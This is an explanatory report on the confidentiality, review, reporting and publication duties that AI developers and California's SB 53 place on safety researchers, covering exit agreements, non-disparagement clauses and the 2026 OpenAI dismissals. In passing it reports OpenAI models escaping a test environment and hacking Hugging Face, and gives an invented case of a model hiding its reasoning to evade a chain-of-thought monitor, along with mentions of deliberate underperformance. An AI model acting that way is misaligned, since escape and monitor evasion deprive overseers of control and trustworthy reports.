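# Publication and disclosure duties that AI developers impose on safety researchers

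## What publication and disclosure duties are there?

AI safety researchers study how AI models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Some work for developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that build the most advanced models. Others work at universities, government institutes or nonprofit organisations such as METR, which assesses developers' models and practices. Publication and disclosure duties determine what these researchers must, may or must not tell others about their findings. Developers set most of these duties in employment contracts, internal rules and agreements with outsiders. A California statute has added more since January 2026.

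In a typical evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They may test what the model can do, in hacking or biology for instance, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Other evaluations examine a company's safety procedures. Developers use the results when deciding on safeguards, and sometimes postpone a release because of them. Developers' own staff and outside evaluators do much the same work, but the outsiders may think of probes that the staff missed. No uniform rules govern these arrangements, and NPR described the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided.

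Much of the imbalance arises because developers hold the evidence. Before release, a model runs only on computers that the developer controls. The developer also has the training records, internal test results and logs of how its own staff use the system. Questioning a released chatbot, which anyone can do, is a poor substitute for this evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company gave outside testers of GPT-5: early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, selected internal results and, for several organisations, the chain of thought, which is the working text that a model writes before its answer. Only OpenAI could provide that text, which testers could use to catch a model underperforming on purpose, something its final answers might never reveal.

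Even a state with investigative powers depends on the company for information. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena and sued it in November. Bonta's office said at the time that it did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's figure for how often OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, more than 80 times, came from OpenAI itself, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

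Employees had complained about this two years earlier. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how large the various risks are. They also wrote that the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company. The point about governments is now somewhat out of date, because California has since legislated.

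### Four kinds of duty

A confidentiality duty forbids a person to reveal specified information. A duty to submit work for review requires a person to show their paper or report to the developer before releasing it, and the developer may then approve, cut, delay or stop it. A reporting duty requires a person to give information to a particular recipient, such as a manager or a state agency, who may keep it secret. A duty to publish requires a person to make a finding public.

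Contracts often combine several of these duties. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators, and one clause lets the evaluator use its own results for research and academic publication. The publication must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator must submit it to OpenAI for written approval beforehand. The clause therefore imposes a confidentiality duty and a review duty, but no duty to publish. The evaluator needs approval even if the draft contains no confidential information.

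A duty to report is also different from a duty to publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), exempts those reports from the state's public records law, so a company can comply fully without the public learning of the incident.

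A rule can require, permit or forbid any of these acts. If a rule only permits someone to publish, they may also decline to. For example, OpenAI decides which outside evaluators' findings are relevant enough to report in its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its testing. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in a survey of companies that it reports these findings "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025).

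A researcher's disclosure duties also depend on the audience. A researcher may have to tell a manager about a finding, be free to tell a regulator, and be forbidden to tell a journalist. SB 53 places its incident-reporting duty on the company rather than on individual employees, so the company may have to disclose something that its employees have no personal duty to disclose.

### Where the duties come from

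Publication and disclosure duties have five main sources, and they differ in who can enforce them and who can rewrite them.

| Source | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment or severance contract | Either party in court; the company also by dismissal or, where the terms allow, by withholding money | Both parties together, usually on the company's draft |
| Company policy | The company, through discipline | The company alone |
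| Access agreement with an outside evaluator | Either party in court; the developer also by refusing further access | Both parties together |
| Public commitment | Usually nobody directly; a state can sometimes sue over a deceptive statement | The company alone |
| Statute | Whomever the statute names | The legislature |

A company can usually enforce a contract with its own staff without going to court. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* recounted that in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had to back away from a policy that threatened the stock grants of departing employees who did not cooperate with the company's exit agreements. Policies can be as forceful as contracts, since breaking one can get a researcher fired. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, an account they dispute, according to Associated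 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's excerpts from its access agreements define confidential information broadly, including the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of any unreleased model, and the terms of the agreement itself. Another excerpt is less restrictive. Its confidentiality duty ends two years after disclosure for everything except trade secrets, and academic publications may freely use results from the version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. Pressure outside the contract may matter as much as its wording. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", because the laboratories can control it.

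A public commitment is a promise to the world at large, made in a blog post, speech or signed declaration. The most prominent recent one is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Among other things, it calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to check each company's safety controls. President Trump called it morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* described it as not legally enforceable.

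Statutes are the only source of duties that a company cannot write or decline to sign, but SB 53 still lets developers write many of the details. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it. The statute lists topics to address, but the company chooses the content. The company may make a material change at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

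### An invented example

In this invented case, Ines is a safety researcher at a California company whose annual revenue is above $500 million, making it a "large frontier developer" under SB 53. Its newest model, still unreleased, writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the company's monitoring software scans that text for signs of trouble. While reviewing logs of engineers using the model for ordinary work, Ines notices that it sometimes acts on considerations missing from its written reasoning. She looks more closely and finds that the missing steps mostly concern ways of getting past the monitor, so she concludes that the model is hiding part of its reasoning.

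Ines first tells her manager, as company policy requires. Because her job is to assess the risk of serious incidents, she is a "covered employee" under the statute. The company therefore may not punish her for telling a superior about a danger of the kind the statute defines, if she has reasonable cause to believe it exists. Once she has told her manager, she has met her reporting duty, even if the manager thinks the finding is a quirk of the logs and files it away.

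Next she considers telling an outside evaluator that is assessing the same model. Her confidentiality duty forbids her to pass on the finding unless the company authorises it. SB 53 does not protect this disclosure, because outside evaluators are not on its list of protected recipients. If the company agrees, the evaluator learns of the finding but has duties of its own. Under terms like those in OpenAI's excerpts, the logs of an unreleased model are confidential, and a review duty requires written approval for any report. Agreements can also treat information from staff separately. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quoted the terms that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, accepted for its work inside OpenAI. They bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish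 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

The regulator is the most complicated audience because the company and Ines are in different positions. The company must report the finding if it is a "critical safety incident". Ines's case closely fits one category in the statute, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is true here because the engineers were doing ordinary work. It must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company's lawyers could argue either way on that point. Some news coverage has missed this category. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the duty as limited to incidents that kill or injure someone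 or cause catastrophic harm, but deception of this kind counts without any injury.

If the company decides that the finding qualifies, it must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the company decides that it doesn't, the office may still learn something about the finding from the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers must send every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Ines may report to the state but has no duty to. The company may not stop her from going to the attorney general or a federal authority if she has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the statute. If she had found the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke deception, the company would not have had to report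 it under this category.

Ines's duty of confidentiality forbids her to post about the finding, and a research paper would have to pass the company's review. The company has no general duty to publish what she found. If it releases the model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, but this duty doesn't apply if it keeps the model for internal use. It may redact the summaries as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the kind of redaction and the reason to the extent those concerns allow. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, so the company could get into trouble for publicly assuring people that its monitors see all of the model's reasoning, but not for staying silent. From 2027 the Office of Emergency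 Services will publish yearly anonymised, aggregated figures on the incidents it has reviewed, which might include Ines's discovery.

### The asymmetry between silence and publication

A developer can enforce a duty of silence, but often nobody can enforce its promise to publish. If Ines posts her finding online, her employer can dismiss her and may be able to sue her for breach of contract. But if the company withholds the finding after its chief executive promised in a blog post to publish every serious safety finding, Ines cannot enforce that promise. Neither can the evaluator or anyone who read the post, because the company made the promise to nobody in particular.

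Real promises of openness have had the same problem. In September 2026 Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the programme OpenAI announced in November was narrower, because it limited which employees evaluators could talk to and gave them no access to the company's internal messaging. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics could object publicly, but they had no agreement that entitled them to more access.

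The asymmetry has exceptions on both sides. Statutes limit the duty of silence, as the example showed, and SB 53 makes a developer's published framework binding until the developer changes it. California is also suing OpenAI, alleging that the company's public assurances about safety are deceptive under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Even if the state wins, a law against deceptive statements is poorly suited to forcing publication, because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

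A contract is the more direct remedy, because an evaluator can hold a developer to its public promise of independence only once that promise is in the contract. Evaluators have had to negotiate for such terms. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought no right to approve a report's full text and only redacted confidential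 information.

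## What may employees say to outsiders?

Nearly all employees of AI developers must keep their company's secrets, and some have also promised never to criticise the company. Company policy also limits which outsiders staff may talk to and through which channels. These rules matter a great deal to safety researchers, who often need to exchange findings with people at other organisations and may be the first to notice that something has gone wrong.

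### Secrets and criticism

A confidentiality duty covers information that a person learned through the job and that the company has not made public, whether it is flattering or embarrassing. The duty normally stops covering a fact once the company publishes it. A non-disparagement clause restricts statements that harm the company's reputation, even if they are true and the speaker learned the facts from a newspaper rather than at work.

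*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces excerpts from OpenAI's old exit agreement, in which departing employees promised to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a manner reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. Defamation and libel generally involve a false statement of fact, but a disparaging or derogatory statement can be true or an opinion, so those two words extended the ban to fair criticism.

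The table applies both duties to four statements that a former employee might make, leaving aside the legal exceptions for whistleblowers.

| Statement | Confidentiality duty | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model did unusually well on a mathematics test | Forbids it | Allows it |
| An unpublished test found that the company's monitoring misses half of all sabotage attempts | Forbids it | Forbids it |
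| The safety framework on the company's website is too weak | Allows it | Forbids it |
| A newspaper was right to call the company's last release reckless | Allows it | Forbids it |

Confidentiality may be the bigger obstacle in practice, as a former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement and later worked at METR argued in a comment under the LessWrong post. Any criticism based on something seen inside the company already breaches a confidentiality agreement, so a non-disparagement clause only adds a restriction on criticism based on public information.

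### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it, and that anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for a set time. OpenAI's staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, and a stake could be worth millions of dollars.

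Piper's second article, which North County Cruisers reproduces, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI sent departing employees a letter saying that to keep their vested equity, they had to sign a general release, a waiver of legal claims against the company, within 60 days. Each side in a contract normally gives something in return for the other's promise, and in this one OpenAI let people keep equity they had already earned. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days. An OpenAI representative told one employee who asked for another week that the agreement required a signature within seven days, and told another that not signing could affect their equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threats to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

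One departing employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation and wrote that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets current and former staff sell their shares. Tender offers were the main way to turn OpenAI equity into money because the shares did not trade on a stock exchange. Someone excluded from all of them would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, while still putting nearly all of that equity's value at risk.

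Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, a day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a termination letter that spelled out the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity, which let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its sole discretion. Gizmodo took the signatures to suggest that Altman did know. Altman's signature makes him responsible for the terms, but he may have signed without reading every clause.

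Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed. The LessWrong post said the number could be above 500, but that figure came from an incomplete list of former staff, not a count of agreements. The post expressed particular concern about former employees who now worked on AI policy or evaluated AI models, including some at the American and British government AI safety institutes. Several people on the original list replied that they had never signed, and their names were removed. Because the agreement itself was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or was unable to voice them.

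OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of the first article. It told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

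The release left questions about equity and tender offers unsettled. At least one former employee had reported losing equity worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign, and Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* said it was unclear whether they would get it back. The employee's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's memo unless the company had threatened to cancel the equity but never did so. On tender offers, OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Piper wanted OpenAI to commit to not excluding anyone from the offers for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

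The emails to former staff also differed. Commenters on LessWrong quoted one in which OpenAI said it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and another that released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The recipient of the second email noticed that the duty to keep the agreement secret still applied, and asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission before mentioning the release in public. The former employee who had gone to METR pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

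### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. He acknowledged that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

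This was narrower than a general release. In a follow-up, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour its non-disparagement obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. The exception for safety concerns also did not specify what counted as a safety concern. A former employee who thought that Anthropic was lobbying against sensible regulation, for example, might have been unsure whether the exception applied.

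*Neel Nanda's Shortform* discloses terms from one of the agreements, which Nanda accepted on leaving Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. Each party promised not to make any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so even a true remark could breach the clause if it was disparaging. The clause made exceptions for disclosures that British employment law protects and for reports of crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities. These exceptions did not cover an ordinary critical essay. A separate clause required both sides to keep the agreement's existence secret.

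Anthropic paid Nanda under the agreement, and also paid for an independent lawyer who explained the terms and negotiated some changes. Nanda had no equity at risk. Nanda nevertheless wrote of having undervalued the freedom to speak, and of not having seriously considered refusing to sign. When Nanda asked in 2024, Anthropic lifted the ban on disparagement and the duty of secrecy.

Nanda then described himself as broadly a fan of the company. His main criticism was that Anthropic might be worsening the race to build more capable models without explaining its reasons clearly enough in public. Silence under such a clause does not necessarily conceal a scandal, but readers could not have known this while the agreement was secret, and they missed a fairly mild criticism that might have been useful.

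### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind put its clause restricting criticism of Google in the contracts of current employees in Britain, so people agreed to it before they had any reason to leave. It became public on 21 October 2026 through two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures, which are reports of wrongdoing or danger that employers cannot legally punish workers for making. He had complained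 about the clause internally in September, but nothing had changed.

Liguori's interview led other British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Two employees spoke to The Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. NDTV reported that they asked not to be named because they feared action from the company. One argued that the public deserves to know about such a consequential technology, and often learns of its harms only when employees speak out.

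On 30 October a Google executive responded by telling staff that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban would end when they left the company. Google did not change existing contracts, although the employees wanted it to amend those too, because an amendment would give them legal certainty.

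Google said that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels, and told LBC that it has strict policies against retaliation (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). These channels may well help someone who wants a manager to fix a problem, but they are no use to someone who wants to warn the public, or who has already left and disagrees with a decision that senior leaders made knowingly.

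### How an unenforced clause can still deter

British law voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. One DeepMind employee doubted that the lifetime ban was enforceable at all, and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Google may have used a standard form without much thought. Either way, the clause can intimidate people, because they have to decide whether to speak before any court rules on it.

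OpenAI's agreement made signatories liable for all damages the company might incur from a breach. Suppose a former engineer sees a 2% chance that a company would sue over a critical article and win $3 million. The expected cost of publishing is then $60,000, before legal fees. The company would probably never sue, partly because a lawsuit could embarrass it. But the engineer would be risking their savings for an article that mostly benefits the public, so they may reasonably stay silent.

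A company's assurance that it will not enforce the clause lowers that risk but does not remove it. Google's executive described what the company intended to do, and a later executive might intend something else. A court might hold Google to the assurance, but a former employee would find out only in a legal dispute. Removing the clause from the contract would avoid the problem, which is presumably why the staff asked for its removal.

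Concern for reputation, as well as money, can keep people quiet. The former OpenAI employee who went to METR could not recall ever worrying about financial penalties, and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The agreement probably still had some effect, because this person wanted a reputation for keeping promises so that developers would trust them with confidential information. A scrupulous person may obey a clause that no court would uphold, and outside evaluators particularly need to appear trustworthy to developers.

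The same commenter thought that informal pressure mattered more than non-disparagement clauses. A developer can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, apply its confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Liguori told the BBC much the same about Google: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. If this is right, deleting the clauses will help less than opponents of the clauses hope. The clause at Google does not silence everyone, since Liguori and Kirsch criticised the company publicly while it was in force. But both had already resigned, and those who stayed spoke anonymously or on an internal platform.

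### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had openly criticised AI development, but OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, not of disparagement. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

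Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a 2025 paper on monitoring models' chain of thought. Wang was a co-author. The paper argued that this working text gives humans a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that developers should preserve it. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI messaging channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

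By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he got OpenAI's permission to speak with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with him.

METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs for its investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. There was some friction inside OpenAI over the scope of METR's work. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property.

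On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

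Balesni said the investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. The table gives the reasons each reported hearing.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
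|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with METR, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property | As for Korbak |
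| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove the access | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang also said, according to Financial Express, that the executive's inbox was mixed in with her own in her phone's mail app and that she could not remove it herself. She said she opened one sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked the IT team again to end her access. If all of this is accurate and OpenAI did not object to the access, the company must have objected to something else, which it has not specified.

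### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they had before. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source for The Information and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They argued that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along.

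They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. In a passage that thezvi quoted, they also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They promised to remain forgiving of good-faith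 mistakes. They also wrote that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, should commit to keeping models monitorable.

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also shared an internal memo, sent to staff the day before the letter appeared online, in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Wang replied that she would wait and see how that worked out.

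OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or what the further breach of trust was. It says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and no court or independent investigator has examined the dismissals.

The missing facts make it hard to judge between the two accounts. The researchers had been pressing OpenAI on a subject that was awkward for it, and Korbak believes that is why he lost his job. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. But OpenAI had a plausible reason to investigate. Someone had apparently leaked details of a model design, which is among the most valuable secrets a developer has. Its investigators suspected a particular outsider, and two of its employees had been messaging him in chats set to delete automatically.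 An employer might reasonably find this alarming even if the chats were innocent. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can sincerely punish a breach of policy while being less patient with employees who have annoyed it.

The dismissals can discourage other staff from talking to outsiders, whichever account is right. Korbak had been assigned to work with METR and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt, but both were dismissed. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell how to avoid it, so their safest course is to talk to outsiders as little as possible. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were doing this. He is an interested party reporting what others told him, but OpenAI staff who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm it publicly.

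### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the team studying how to control superintelligent AI, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on the same team. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was not clear what information they were alleged to have leaked.

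Aschenbrenner later said that the leak was a pretext and that he was fired for taking concerns about OpenAI's security to the board. In both his case and the 2026 case, the company alleged mishandled information, and the researchers said that the real reason was their advocacy. But Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for, whereas the three researchers in 2026 say they received only vague oral explanations. thezvi suggested that the earlier case may have influenced the later one, since the specific reason OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner made the company look worse. A company that has learned this will give less detail about later firings, even when it has good reasons for them.

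According to thezvi, most people outside OpenAI who discussed the 2026 dismissals believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. The exit agreements and the Aschenbrenner case justify some suspicion of the company, but they are not evidence of what Korbak, Balesni and Wang did.

### What serving employees say in public

Many employees speak publicly about the dangers of AI. The largest example is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if AI research sped up beyond human control, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. By the day after its publication, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers had signed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee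 Open Letter*.

Andrew Trask compared an early count of signatures with the number of employees that each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough because they are based on LinkedIn profiles rather than staff records. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety, and Google DeepMind's vice president for AI safety. Wang, who had coined "pacing" in this sense, also signed.

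The letter shows that developers let large numbers of staff take a public position on AI policy, but it is much weaker evidence that staff are free to criticise their employer. It contained no confidential information and blamed no company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so their employees took little risk by signing. Google's lower share might reflect greater caution, but it might equally reflect different opinions or less effort to collect signatures there.

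Posts by individual employees are better evidence. While Balesni and Korbak were working on AI safety at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated this for a time. Its research leaders wrote that they had valued the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and had championed their voices.

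A few weeks or months later, both men had lost their jobs. This doesn't prove that they lost them because of the posts, but it makes the posts less reassuring as examples for others. When thezvi wrote about the dismissals in October, current OpenAI employees had not commented on them, although they had commented freely on other subjects before. Lawyers may have advised them to stay quiet, or they may have known too little to comment. Criticism of OpenAI by named staff in the months since would be a better measure of how free they feel than anything they posted in the summer.

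### Rules for contact with outside organisations

No general OpenAI policy on how employees may work with outside safety organisations has become public since the researchers asked for one, though the company may have given staff clearer instructions internally. The nearest thing to public rules is the terms OpenAI agreed in November 2026 with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the evaluators' access would include discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

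Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports that outside evaluators may hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve management before talking to anyone else. OpenAI said that evaluators can ask to speak with other employees. The article retells an NPR report, and Pravda.ru, a Russian site, is not a strong source.

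This is an improvement for approved employees, because a conversation the company has arranged is unlikely to count as an unsanctioned channel. Everyone else has a clearer rule but less freedom. An engineer not on the list who notices something worrying cannot simply mention it to an evaluator working in the same building. The requirement to involve management may also deter employees whose concern is about management. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping its designs from leaking through casual conversation, but it could protect them by restricting what employees may discuss instead of which employees may talk to evaluators.

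The three dismissed researchers rejected the November terms. They argued that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, thezvi reported. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, he watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these conversations were necessary after Altman had promised employee-like access.

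Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, Anthropic employees should share information with the evaluator unless it falls into an excluded category, such as model architectures.

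## How do developers review papers before publication?

Researchers who work for a developer usually have to submit their papers to company staff for review before publication. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all review research in some form, but none has published its full rules. Google's procedure in 2020 and 2021 is the best documented, because journalists obtained internal emails, policy pages and a recording of a staff meeting during a dispute over it. Google has since revised its rules, and other companies' procedures may differ.

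### The steps of a review

Google asked staff to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before researching certain subjects, Reuters reported in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the policy and public relations staff about one paper before she had written it. Platformer published the full text of her email about what happened next in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, along with an email to staff from Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research.

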